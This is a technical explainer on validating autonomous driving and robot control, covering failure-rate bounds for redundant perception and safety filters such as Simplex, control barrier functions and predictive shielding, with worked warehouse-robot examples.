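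Adding a radar-based detector to the camera-based one puts another factor in the product of failure rates, since a vehicle now goes unnoticed only if both detectors fail. The two failures need not be fully independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a part *c-approximately independent* of the others if the failure of the others makes it at most *c* times as likely to fail. If the system fails only when *T* such parts fail together, the probability of system failure is at most *c<sup>T</sup>* times the product of the parts' separate failure rates.

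In their example, three parts each fail about once in a million examples and *c* is 1.1, so the bound is 1.1³ × (10<sup>−6</sup>)³ = 1.331 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. By their formula, about 16 million examples without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that each part fails less than once in a million. The same examples can test all three parts. Testing the combined system directly would take about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> examples.

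### How much independence the bound needs

The result depends heavily on *c*, so the table repeats the example with other values. It also gives a tighter bound, which uses *c*² instead of *c*³ because the first part to fail needs no allowance for other failures.

| *c* | Chance that a part fails once the others have | Published bound (*c*³) | Tighter bound (*c*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−18</sup> | 10<sup>−18</sup> |
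| 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000,000 | 1.33 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 1.21 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 1,000,000 | certain | 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |

With *c* = 1,000, the published bound is about 750 million times weaker than with *c* = 1.1. An ordinary situation can produce such a value. Suppose three detectors fail only in glare from a low sun, which affects one example in a thousand, and in glare each detector fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others. Each fails once in a million examples overall, but all three fail together with probability 10<sup>−3</sup> × (10<sup>−3</sup>)³ = 10<sup>−12</sup>, a million times as often as independent detectors would. If all three read the same camera and glare blinds it completely, they always fail together, so the second and third detectors add no safety.

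Mobileye's later version of the argument tolerates dependence better. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), three sensing systems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, so the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong together. A mistake can be a miss, where the car fails to notice a danger, or a ghost, where it brakes hard for a danger that does not exist. If each system makes each kind of mistake with probability at most *p*, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6*cp*², where *c* is larger when the systems' errors are more dependent. The target is one such mistake in 10<sup>9</sup> hours. Each system may then err about once in 80,000 examples if *c* = 1, or once in 2.4 million if *c* = 1,000, which still requires about 400 times less testing than a rate of one in a billion.

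Considerable dependence is therefore acceptable if engineers can put a limit on *c*. They cannot establish that limit by testing each part separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, showed that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system. A joint failure of the parts is a failure of the whole system, so testers have to wait just as long to observe one.

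They also calculated that two parts with the same failure rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their failures fail together with probability about ρ*p* + *p*², which corresponds to *c* ≈ 1 + ρ/*p*. For parts that fail once in a million, a correlation of only 0.001 makes *c* about 1,000. In their most favourable case for a German car, a direct test of perception needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two fully independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

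Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters. It was 0.71 when the networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Penalising shared errors during training pushed the correlation below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit was most effective, bringing the average correlation to about 0.25 without any penalty.

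These networks misread about one letter in ten, and many of their shared errors probably came from letters that are hard for any reader. Errors that occur once in a million may have more varied causes, and radar differs from a camera much more than one view of a digit differs from another. The experiment shows that training two networks separately does not guarantee independent errors, but it gives no estimate of *c* for a real car.

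The remaining reasons for expecting independence are physical. *On a Formal Model* argues that radar copes with bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, a laser range finder, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report ghosts, or objects that aren't there. These two kinds of error are counted separately in the bound. The ghosts would also make the car slow down, which would make an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous. This is a sensible defence for fog, though it depends on the lidar not missing objects too.

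Separating the parts does not help when poor visibility affects the cameras they all use. Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, includes a monitor meant to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated the monitor's failures in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that in several crashes the monitor gave no timely warning, and FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026, according to its letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Because the investigators started from crashes, their findings do not show how often the monitor worked, but they do show that one condition, such as glare, can make a driving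 system and its monitor fail together.

### Failures that no module test can find

For a whole controller, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the failure rates of its modules. If P[*g<sub>j</sub>*] is the probability that module *j* fails, and all the modules work together at least half the time, then

P[system fails] ≤ 2 Σ P[*g<sub>j</sub>*] + P[system fails | no module fails].

The last term covers crashes that happen although every module works as specified. The paper compares these with a sudden tyre explosion and assumes that their probability is close to zero. But the term also includes every danger the specification omits. A detector specified to report only vehicles and whole pedestrians meets its specification when it ignores a pair of feet under a van. If such a case causes a failure once in ten million examples, the system's failure rate is about 10<sup>−7</sup>, even if the bound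 for each module is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Only tests of the complete system can show that this term is small, and those tests again need about 1/ε examples.

This gap is serious because the last term is largest where a modular design is weakest. A narrow interface makes modules easier to specify and test, but it also creates more situations where they all pass and the robot still does the wrong thing.

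The assumption that dangerous objects are easy to detect can also fail. A child who steps out from behind a van is dangerous because the van hid the child until the last moment. In the earlier example, if the detector missed dangerous vehicles a hundred times as often as vehicles in general, the module would fail once in 100,000 examples instead of once in ten million. Testers could measure the miss rate for dangerous vehicles, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 examples of dangerous positions. Collecting those from ordinary driving would take about 30 million examples, as many as testing the module directly. Testing the detector separately would need fewer examples only if testers could stage the dangerous cases on a track or in simulation.

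### Redundancy and modularity

In a chain of perception, prediction and planning, a failure in any one module can cause a crash, so dividing the chain into more modules only adds terms to the sum of failure probabilities. The probabilities multiply when several parts must fail together to cause a crash, such as a camera-based and a radar-based detector. The argument from multiplication therefore supports redundancy, whether or not each redundant part is itself modular. Three end-to-end networks, each with its own type of sensor, could benefit in the same way.

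A separate override is one form of redundancy. If a jointly trained network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and an override misses one such error in 10,000, the robot crashes from this cause once in a billion hours. Engineers would have to measure the override's miss rate in the situations where the network errs. A rate measured in ordinary driving could be far too low, especially if the override relies on the network's perception.

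In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a general Mobileye design in which a Primary system proposes an answer, a Guardian accepts or rejects it, and a Fallback supplies another answer after a rejection. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the combined failure rate is at most about 3ε². *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a fallback trajectory when at least two safety constraints, each computed from a separate sensor channel, are violated. However, engineers using this framework may not relax one channel's safety standard on the grounds that other channels exist, so the framework gives less credit for redundancy than Mobileye's calculation does.

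The rest of the 2016 argument does support modules inside the task policy. A network trained only on driving actions learns little from a farm machine parked on the verge, because the correct action is to drive on. A detector trained to find every vehicle can learn from that machine how to recognise one that is blocking the lane. Its developers can also test it on every vehicle in a recording, including the many that never affected the car.

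### Mobileye's case for compound systems

Seven years later, in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving* (2023), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called an end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving. They thought it insufficient because regulators could not dictate its exact behaviour, correcting one mistake might introduce others, and its failures would remain too frequent. They thought it unnecessary because engineers could combine smaller, specialised networks with ordinary code.

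Their 2024 post *Autonomous decisions* restates the case in terms of bias and variance. *Bias* is error that occurs because a design cannot represent some part of reality, such as details that an interface leaves out. *Variance* is error that occurs because a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Modules add bias and reduce variance. An end-to-end network has less bias but more variance, and needs much more data to compensate. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider the added bias of modules acceptable and cite Waymo as evidence that an engineered system can drive safely despite it.

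To show how slowly more data may help, they imagine a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, with 1,000 unsolved rare situations. Each situation causes a failure once in a billion hours, so the fleet has one failure a day on average. Making the cars ten times safer means fixing about 900 of the situations, which they estimate would take around three years. Their own assumptions imply a longer time, because failures become rarer as situations are fixed. Adding up the expected waits between failures as the number of unsolved situations falls from 1,000 to 100 gives about 2,300 days, or a little over six years. They acknowledge that nobody knows how real rare cases are distributed, and a few common ones would be much quicker to fix.

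*Navigating The Path* adds an artificial example of training on several sensors at once. Two sensors are easy to interpret and a third is hard, and each is wrong independently with probability ε. Training on each sensor separately and taking a majority vote reduces the error to around ε². A network trained jointly on all three soon learns to use the easy sensors, and is then uncertain only in the rare cases where those two disagree. It can learn to interpret the hard sensor only from those cases, so the network's error stays near ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn that sensor alone. Real sensor data may not behave like this, but the example shows how joint training can waste the hardware's redundancy.

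Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves give one reply to these arguments. *Autonomous decisions* accepts that an end-to-end network can have a second output that lists surrounding objects, as Tesla's network does with its auxiliary tasks. The network then learns from the farm machine on the verge just as a separate detector would, so it needs much less training data. The second output helps less with validation, because testing the object list puts an upper bound on the network's crash rate only if its driving depends on that list, and the driving output may use other features.

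Larger fleets and simulation shrink the gap further. NHTSA's investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik. If each drove an hour a day under FSD, the six-year wait in Mobileye's example would fall to about two years. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists simulation, tests of selected dangerous scenarios and measurements of near-collisions as ways to reduce the road miles needed. Gottschalk and colleagues also consider synthetic images promising, but warn that simulated worlds still lack much of the variety of real ones. Developers of modular cars can use the same tools to look for failures that tests of separate modules miss.

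Mobileye has moved towards a mixture of the two approaches. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes its architecture as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, and *Navigating The Path* says the company keeps an end-to-end output as a redundant component. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires developers to eliminate unreasonable risks as well as achieve a low failure rate, because human crash statistics include drunk and careless drivers.

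Tesla has meanwhile put its approach into commercial service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026 in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA estimates the total number of Cybercabs at 1,000. If all of them drove day and night at 25 miles per hour without a fatal crash, it would take about 15 months to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

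## How a safety override decides when to step in

An override prevents a crash only if it acts while the fallback can still work. How early it must act depends on the robot's speed, its brakes and how often it can change its action.

Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at *v* = 2 m/s towards a pallet *d* = 1.15 m away. It can brake at *B* = 2 m/s², so it needs *v*²/2*B* = 1 m to stop, and it chooses a new action every *T* = 0.1 seconds. The task policy outputs a command to hold speed. If the override allowed this, the robot would travel 20 cm before it could act again, leaving only 0.95 m, and would hit the pallet at about 0.45 m/s even with full braking. The override must therefore brake fully now, which stops the robot 15 cm short of the pallet.

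The delivery robot's rule of braking for anything within a metre would fail here. It would do nothing at 1.15 m and brake too late at 0.95 m. More capable overrides predict where the proposed action would take the robot and whether a fallback would still work from there. Many are *safety filters*, which check every proposed action and change it only when it would break a safety condition.

### Checking a planned path

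The simplest kind of forecast checks the policy's planned path against a list of rules. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added such a check to a learned planner for self-driving cars at Woven Planet, part of Toyota. The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving. It received the positions of other road users from a separate perception system, so the task policy was modular.

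The override, which they called a fallback layer, ran three groups of checks on each planned path:

- whether the path exceeded limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes)
- whether it ran a red light or stop sign, violated another driver's right of way or left the drivable surface
- whether it overlapped the predicted position of another road user, or came too close to one in distance or time.

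The car followed the planner's path if it passed every check. Otherwise, the layer generated alternative paths along the lanes. Each one held a steady speed, kept a distance from the vehicle ahead or made an emergency stop. The layer ran the same checks on these paths and, of those that passed, chose the one closest to the planner's.

Vitelli and colleagues compared the same planner with and without this layer in closed-loop simulation, using 80 hours of recorded city driving cut into 25-second scenes.

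| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Vitelli and colleagues counted a collision whenever the vehicle came within 5 cm of a road user, a fixed obstacle or the road boundary, and passive driving whenever it fell behind the human driver's recorded position while travelling more than 5 m/s slower. They consider the rise in passive driving necessary to reduce collisions. With the override, collisions stayed close to zero even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving, whereas the planner alone improved only slowly with more data. In this test, the override did more to prevent collisions than extra training data did.

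The simulation probably overstates how well the override works. It replayed the perception system's recorded output, so objects that perception had missed were absent from the simulation, and collisions with them were not counted. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid the car. A following driver would therefore brake when the car stopped unexpectedly, which hides one of the risks of passive driving. The collision count also measured much the same things as the layer's own checks. Even so, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is more than 2,000 times the human rate of reported crashes, although the simulated count includes near-contacts that nobody would report.

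Vitelli and colleagues also drove just over 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. 150 miles is far too short to estimate a crash rate, and they report no road test without the layer.

A path can pass every check and still take the car somewhere with no good fallback. In one of the remaining failures in simulation, the car was following an approved path close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. By then, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from the vehicle. In the warehouse, a policy that plans only the next metre of travel may offer a path that never touches the pallet but ends with the robot 15 cm away from it and still moving at 2 m/s.

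### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* avoids this problem by keeping the robot in situations that the fallback can handle. It combines an advanced controller that does the task, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without shutting anything down. They describe a plant that never adopted a successful process improvement because the last attempt to modify its control program had halted production and the manager did not want to try again. Simplex uses different controllers, which may produce different outputs as long as each meets the same safety requirements. Taking a majority vote among several copies of a program does not make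 upgrades safer, because a new version has no effect until most of the copies run it, and at that point a bug in it makes the system fail.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast, unverified one and a slow one proved correct. A computer can run the fast program, check whether its output is in order, and use the slow program if the output is wrong or late. Robot commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. But the override only needs to check whether the simple controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards, and if so, it lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

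The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. If the warehouse robot's simple controller always brakes fully, this region contains every combination of speed *v* and distance *d* for which *d* ≥ *v*²/2*B*. Holding speed for one step would take the robot out of the region, so the switch selects the brake.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

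The simple controller must also run on time, and faults in the advanced one must not corrupt it. Neural networks make timing harder. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make individual delays highly variable. The warehouse robot travels another 20 cm for each 0.1 seconds of delay, so its brake controller cannot wait for the network to finish.

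Switching can make a robot's motion jerky. After three steps of full braking, the warehouse robot has slowed to 1.4 m/s and could hold that speed for one step without leaving the recoverable region. The switch therefore returns control to the policy, but 0.1 seconds later the robot must brake fully again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, contrasts such switches with filters that adjust the command gradually.

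### Making the smallest correction

Many gradual filters use a *control barrier function*, *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit of safety and negative beyond it. For the warehouse robot, a natural choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*B*), the gap that would remain after full braking. At the moment, *h* is 0.15 m.

The robot stays safe if *h* never decreases once it reaches zero, a result that dates from the 1940s. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which applies a condition throughout the safe region. In its simplest form, the condition is

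d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the policy proposes action *u*<sub>task</sub>, the filter applies the action *u* that minimises |*u* − *u*<sub>task</sub>|² while satisfying this condition. A proposal that already satisfies it goes through unchanged. Because the condition is linear in *u* for a large class of robots, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

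If the warehouse robot accelerates at *a*, its margin changes at the rate d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*B*). With the example's numbers, the condition becomes *a* ≤ 0.15α − 2. The policy proposed *a* = 0, so the filter replaces it with the gentlest braking that satisfies the limit.

| α (per second) | Distance at which a robot travelling at 2 m/s begins to brake | Braking if the pallet first appears at 1.15 m |
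|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m | 1.85 m/s² |
| 5 | 1.4 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 10 | 1.2 m | 0.50 m/s² |

The filter intervenes early when α is small and almost at the last moment when α is large. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, an α much above 10 would be unsafe, because *h* could fall below zero before the next correction. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

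Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. If the pallet first appears at 0.95 m, *h* is −0.05 m and the condition requires more braking than the robot can produce. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that identify where such an action exists for robots whose motion follows linear equations.

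A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that adding a filter to a controller that reliably reaches its goal can create new points away from the goal where the robot comes to rest. If the warehouse robot's policy drives straight at a goal behind the pallet, the smallest correction slows the robot without steering it around the pallet, and it may stay stopped there indefinitely.

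### Keeping a stopping plan in hand

A *predictive safety filter* lets the policy act only if the filter can find a complete plan for reaching safety afterwards. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that searches at each step for a sequence of *N* actions, *u*<sub>0</sub> to *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub>. It minimises |*u*<sub>task</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>| to keep the first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal, *u*<sub>task</sub>. A model of the robot, *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>i</sub>*), predicts each state from the previous state and action. Every state and action must respect the safety and actuator limits, and the last state must belong to a *terminal safe set*, from which engineers already know how to keep the robot safe. The set of states in which the robot is standing still is often suitable.

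The robot carries out only *u*<sub>0</sub>, and the filter then searches for a new plan. If it finds none, the robot continues with the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in safety.

One step ago, the warehouse robot was 1.35 m from the pallet. The filter found a plan to hold speed for one step and then brake fully for ten, so it let the policy hold speed and saved the braking part as a backup. Now, at 1.15 m, no safe plan begins by holding speed. The safe plan closest to holding speed brakes at 0.48 m/s² for one step and fully after that, stopping the robot just as it reaches the pallet. A real filter would add some clearance. If the search for a new plan fails, the robot follows the saved plan, braking fully and stopping 15 cm short of the pallet.

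Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for an imperfect model. Their full version surrounds the planned path with a growing range of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and it requires the whole range to be safe. They illustrated it on a simulated pendulum.

A simpler related method, *model predictive shielding*, uses one ready-made fallback instead of searching for a plan. It simulates one more step of the policy followed by the fallback, and lets the policy continue only if that sequence is safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this can be too cautious, because a fallback that would fail after one step may work after several seconds. They compare it with *gatekeeper*, which one of them helped develop. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and uses the latest safe one.

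In one simulation, an obstacle as wide as a corridor sweeps along it at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot's only refuge on the way to its goal is a pocket in the wall. With shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal, but with gatekeeper it did. The policy was in control 55.3 per cent of the time with shielding and 87.5 per cent with gatekeeper, averaged over only five trials. Gatekeeper also looks up to 22 seconds ahead in this task, compared with about 12 for shielding, so it depends more on correctly forecasting the obstacle's movement.

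### What a guarantee assumes

Many of these filters come with a mathematical proof that the robot will stay safe, but the proof depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. A range error of 0.2 m is enough to make the filter fail in the warehouse.

Suppose the range finder overstates every distance by 0.2 m. When the pallet is 1.15 m away, the filter receives a reading of 1.35 m. It calculates that the robot can hold its speed for one more step and still have 1.15 m left to stop, so it allows the action. After that step, the pallet is actually 0.95 m away. The filter now brakes fully, but the robot hits the pallet at about 0.45 m/s, even though every calculation was correct for the reading it used.

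Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a braking condition with an allowance for such errors. An acceleration *a* is safe for the next step if

2*B*(*d* − ε) > *v*² + (*a* + *B*)(*aT*² + 2*Tv*),

where *d* is the measured distance and ε is the allowance. With ε = 0, the warehouse robot needs more than 1.2 m to hold its speed and more than 1.0 m to brake fully. With ε = 0.2 m, these distances rise to 1.4 m and 1.2 m. At a reading of 1.35 m, the filter would therefore have begun braking in time.

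The allowance works only if engineers know how large the error can be. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a method for verifying such a limit for an object detector, and that the limit may not cover every way detectors fail. If a detector misses the pallet entirely, it produces no distance for the allowance to correct.

The filter's model of motion must also be accurate. If a wet floor reduces the robot's braking from 2 to 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 1.25 m to stop and will hit the pallet if it starts braking 1.15 m away. The model must include the movement of people and objects around the robot. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers a metre during the second the robot takes to brake on a dry floor, which doubles the distance it needs.

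A safe fallback must always be available. Hunt and colleagues assume that in every state the robot can reach through safe actions, at least one safe action is available. Braking usually meets this requirement for a robot on an empty warehouse floor, but stopping may be dangerous on a level crossing or in the path of a forklift.

Finally, the definition of "unsafe" must be complete. A filter that checks only the distance to obstacles will let the robot drive off the edge of a loading dock. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation does not account for this kind of failure, in which the robot crashes even though every part works as specified.

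### Working from camera images

A filter for a robot arm must account for each object's role in the task as well as its position. If it keeps the arm away from everything, the arm can never pick up the cup a user asked for. Earlier filters used a vision-language model, a large network that answers questions about images, to identify the obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Model Already Knows* that these models are too slow to run at every control step. The filters typically ran them only at the start of the task, so their information went out of date as soon as an obstacle moved.

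Park and colleagues found the missing information in the task policy itself. Their policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, was a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. A few of its *attention heads*, components that weight some parts of the input more heavily than others, concentrate on the object the arm is about to approach.

The Knows filter adds up how much one attention head attends to each object over recent steps and adjusts for the object's size. If one object clearly leads, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper away from the obstacles while a camera-based tracker updates their positions.

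Park and colleagues tested Knows in simulation against a filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start but no updates. The table shows their results averaged over four groups of tasks.

| | Collisions, fixed obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Task done without collision, fixed obstacles | Task done without collision, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% | 16% | 21% |
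| True position at start only | 21% | 71% | 59% | 26% |
| Knows | 27% | 27% | 57% | 56% |

The filter with the true position had fewer collisions in seven of the eight fixed-obstacle settings, but it was almost useless once obstacles moved. For moving obstacles, current but imperfect information was much more useful than an exact but outdated position. Knows still allowed collisions in about a quarter of the runs, probably in part because it protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things. Reading the target from the policy also makes the filter less independent, because if the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter will remove that object from its list of obstacles.

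*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that accepts a safety rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box". A trained network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have if it took the proposed action and then behaved as safely as it could. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a similar action with a higher estimate. The researchers trained one version on the simulator's true object positions and another on camera images, and tested each on 50 simulated scenes per task.

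In a table-wiping task, the robot hit a forbidden object in 84 per cent of scenes without a filter. A single filter for all the rules reduced this to 48 per cent with true positions as input and 72 per cent with images. Separate filters for each forbidden object reduced it to 18 and 58 per cent respectively. In a second task, moving a block past obstacles, the collision rate with the single filter was 46 per cent with either input, but the robot completed 60 per cent of runs with true positions and 40 per cent with images. Every filter reduced success in these two tasks. In a third task, stacking three blocks in a set order, the filters raised success from zero to between 28 and 52 per cent, because the unfiltered robot always reached for the wrong block first. None of the filters guarantees that the robot will obey the rules.

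Training such a filter requires someone to label which situations break the rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could do this labelling, using 250 images of violations and 250 safe images. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, recognising 56.4 per cent of the violations and 95.2 per cent of the safe images. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6 per cent of the violations but wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe images. A filter that relied on these judgements would either miss many violations or often interrupt the robot needlessly.

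### Varying caution with the policy's confidence

Engineers usually fix a safety filter's level of caution in advance. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, October 2026) proposes adjusting it continuously according to how familiar the policy is with its surroundings. When the filter's assumptions hold, every setting is safe and extra caution only slows the robot down, but a larger margin may still prevent a crash if those assumptions fail.

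Their filter uses a step-by-step form of the barrier condition, *h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *h<sub>t</sub>* ≥ −γ*h<sub>t</sub>*, so γ is the largest fraction of the margin that the robot may lose in one step. The warehouse robot would start braking 3.5 m from the pallet with γ = 0.08, and about 1.4 m from it with γ = 0.55. Borquez and Fisac vary γ between these two values, using the higher one when the policy's confidence is high.

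One study estimated confidence by training a separate network to reconstruct the policy's sensor readings. A poor reconstruction indicates unfamiliar surroundings. The study tested the idea in a simulator for small racing cars, using an end-to-end policy trained only on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The test tracks had sharp corners in both directions. In half the tests, the simulator also reduced the tyres' grip without changing the safety filter's model.

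| 60 laps per method and condition | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| Always cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the cautious one and faster by 1.2 seconds a lap with normal grip and 0.5 seconds with low grip. This small gain comes from one preliminary set of simulations. The result also depended on a coincidence, as Borquez and Fisac acknowledge. The confidence network cannot detect grip, but its confidence fell at the sharp corners because they looked unfamiliar, and those were also where poor grip made the filter's model wrong. On a familiar corner covered in ice, confidence would probably stay high,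 and the filter would leave the car its smallest safety margin.

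## Why adding an override can make a trained policy fail

After a safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the task policy must continue from wherever the robot ends up. If developers trained the policy without the filter, it may never have encountered that situation.

A trained policy is reliable only in situations like those it encountered in training. An override changes some of the robot's actions, and therefore the situations the policy encounters afterwards. If the policy was trained without the override, some of those situations are unfamiliar, and its actions in them are unreliable.

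Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, express this in terms of probability. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) be how often situation *s* occurs in the training demonstrations, and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*s*) how often it occurs when the robot runs with the filter. Training makes the policy's average error small under *p*<sub>0</sub>, but the robot's performance depends on the average error under *p*<sub>S</sub>. If errors range from 0 to 1 and average ε under *p*<sub>0</sub>, the average under *p*<sub>S</sub> can be as high as

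ε + ½ ∫ |*p*<sub>S</sub>(*s*) − *p*<sub>0</sub>(*s*)| d*s*.

The second term is zero when the two distributions match, so the training result still holds. If the filter sends the robot only to situations that never occur in the demonstrations, the term is 1 and the training result no longer provides any guarantee.

The robot can fail in this way even when both parts meet their specifications. The policy copies the expert well in situations like the demonstrated ones, and the filter keeps the robot out of unsafe states. Neither specification covers finishing the task after an intervention. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count such cases in the last term of their sum of failure rates, which covers system failures that occur without any module failing.

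### An arm pushed off its path

Suppose a robot arm is putting red blocks in a box while a person takes green blocks from the same table. Its policy learned from 50 demonstrations recorded without a safety filter. In all of them, the gripper stayed within a band about ten centimetres wide on its way to the block.

The gripper is halfway to a red block when a person's hand crosses in front of it. The policy outputs an action that would continue toward the block. A filter based on a control barrier function replaces this with an action that moves the gripper a centimetre to the side. The hand keeps coming, and the filter makes a similar correction at each step. After twenty steps, the gripper is 20 cm off its path and the robot has not touched the hand.

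When the person withdraws, the filter lets the policy's actions through again. But the wrist camera now shows the edge of the table instead of the block it showed in every demonstration, and the joint angles match none in the recordings. The network outputs an action for any input, but it was not trained to choose a good one in this situation. The gripper may hover, close on empty air or drift further away. Its next position is just as unfamiliar, so its errors compound, as they did for the delivery robot that drifted towards the kerb. Here, though, the filter caused a large deviation within a second or two.

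### Braking along the intended path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, observed this behaviour on a real arm and designed a filter, PACS, to avoid it. PACS can slow or stop the arm along the policy's planned path but never pushes it off that path.

The policies used with PACS output a short sequence of actions at a time, which PACS joins into a smooth trajectory. Like a predictive safety filter, PACS lets the arm continue only while a safe stopping motion is available, and otherwise carries out the last stopping motion it verified. That motion must stay on the same path and end before a person could reach the arm, allowing for the person's possible movements and for measurement errors. The arm may arrive late, but it stays on a path that resembles the demonstrations.

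Römer and colleagues first tested PACS in simulation, with a ball moving across the table as the hazard. The three tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. Each task had its own policy, trained on 200 demonstrations.

| Success rate, 100 runs | Cube | Can | Square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, direct control of the gripper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
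| No protection, control through joint angles | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, arm must be still before any contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
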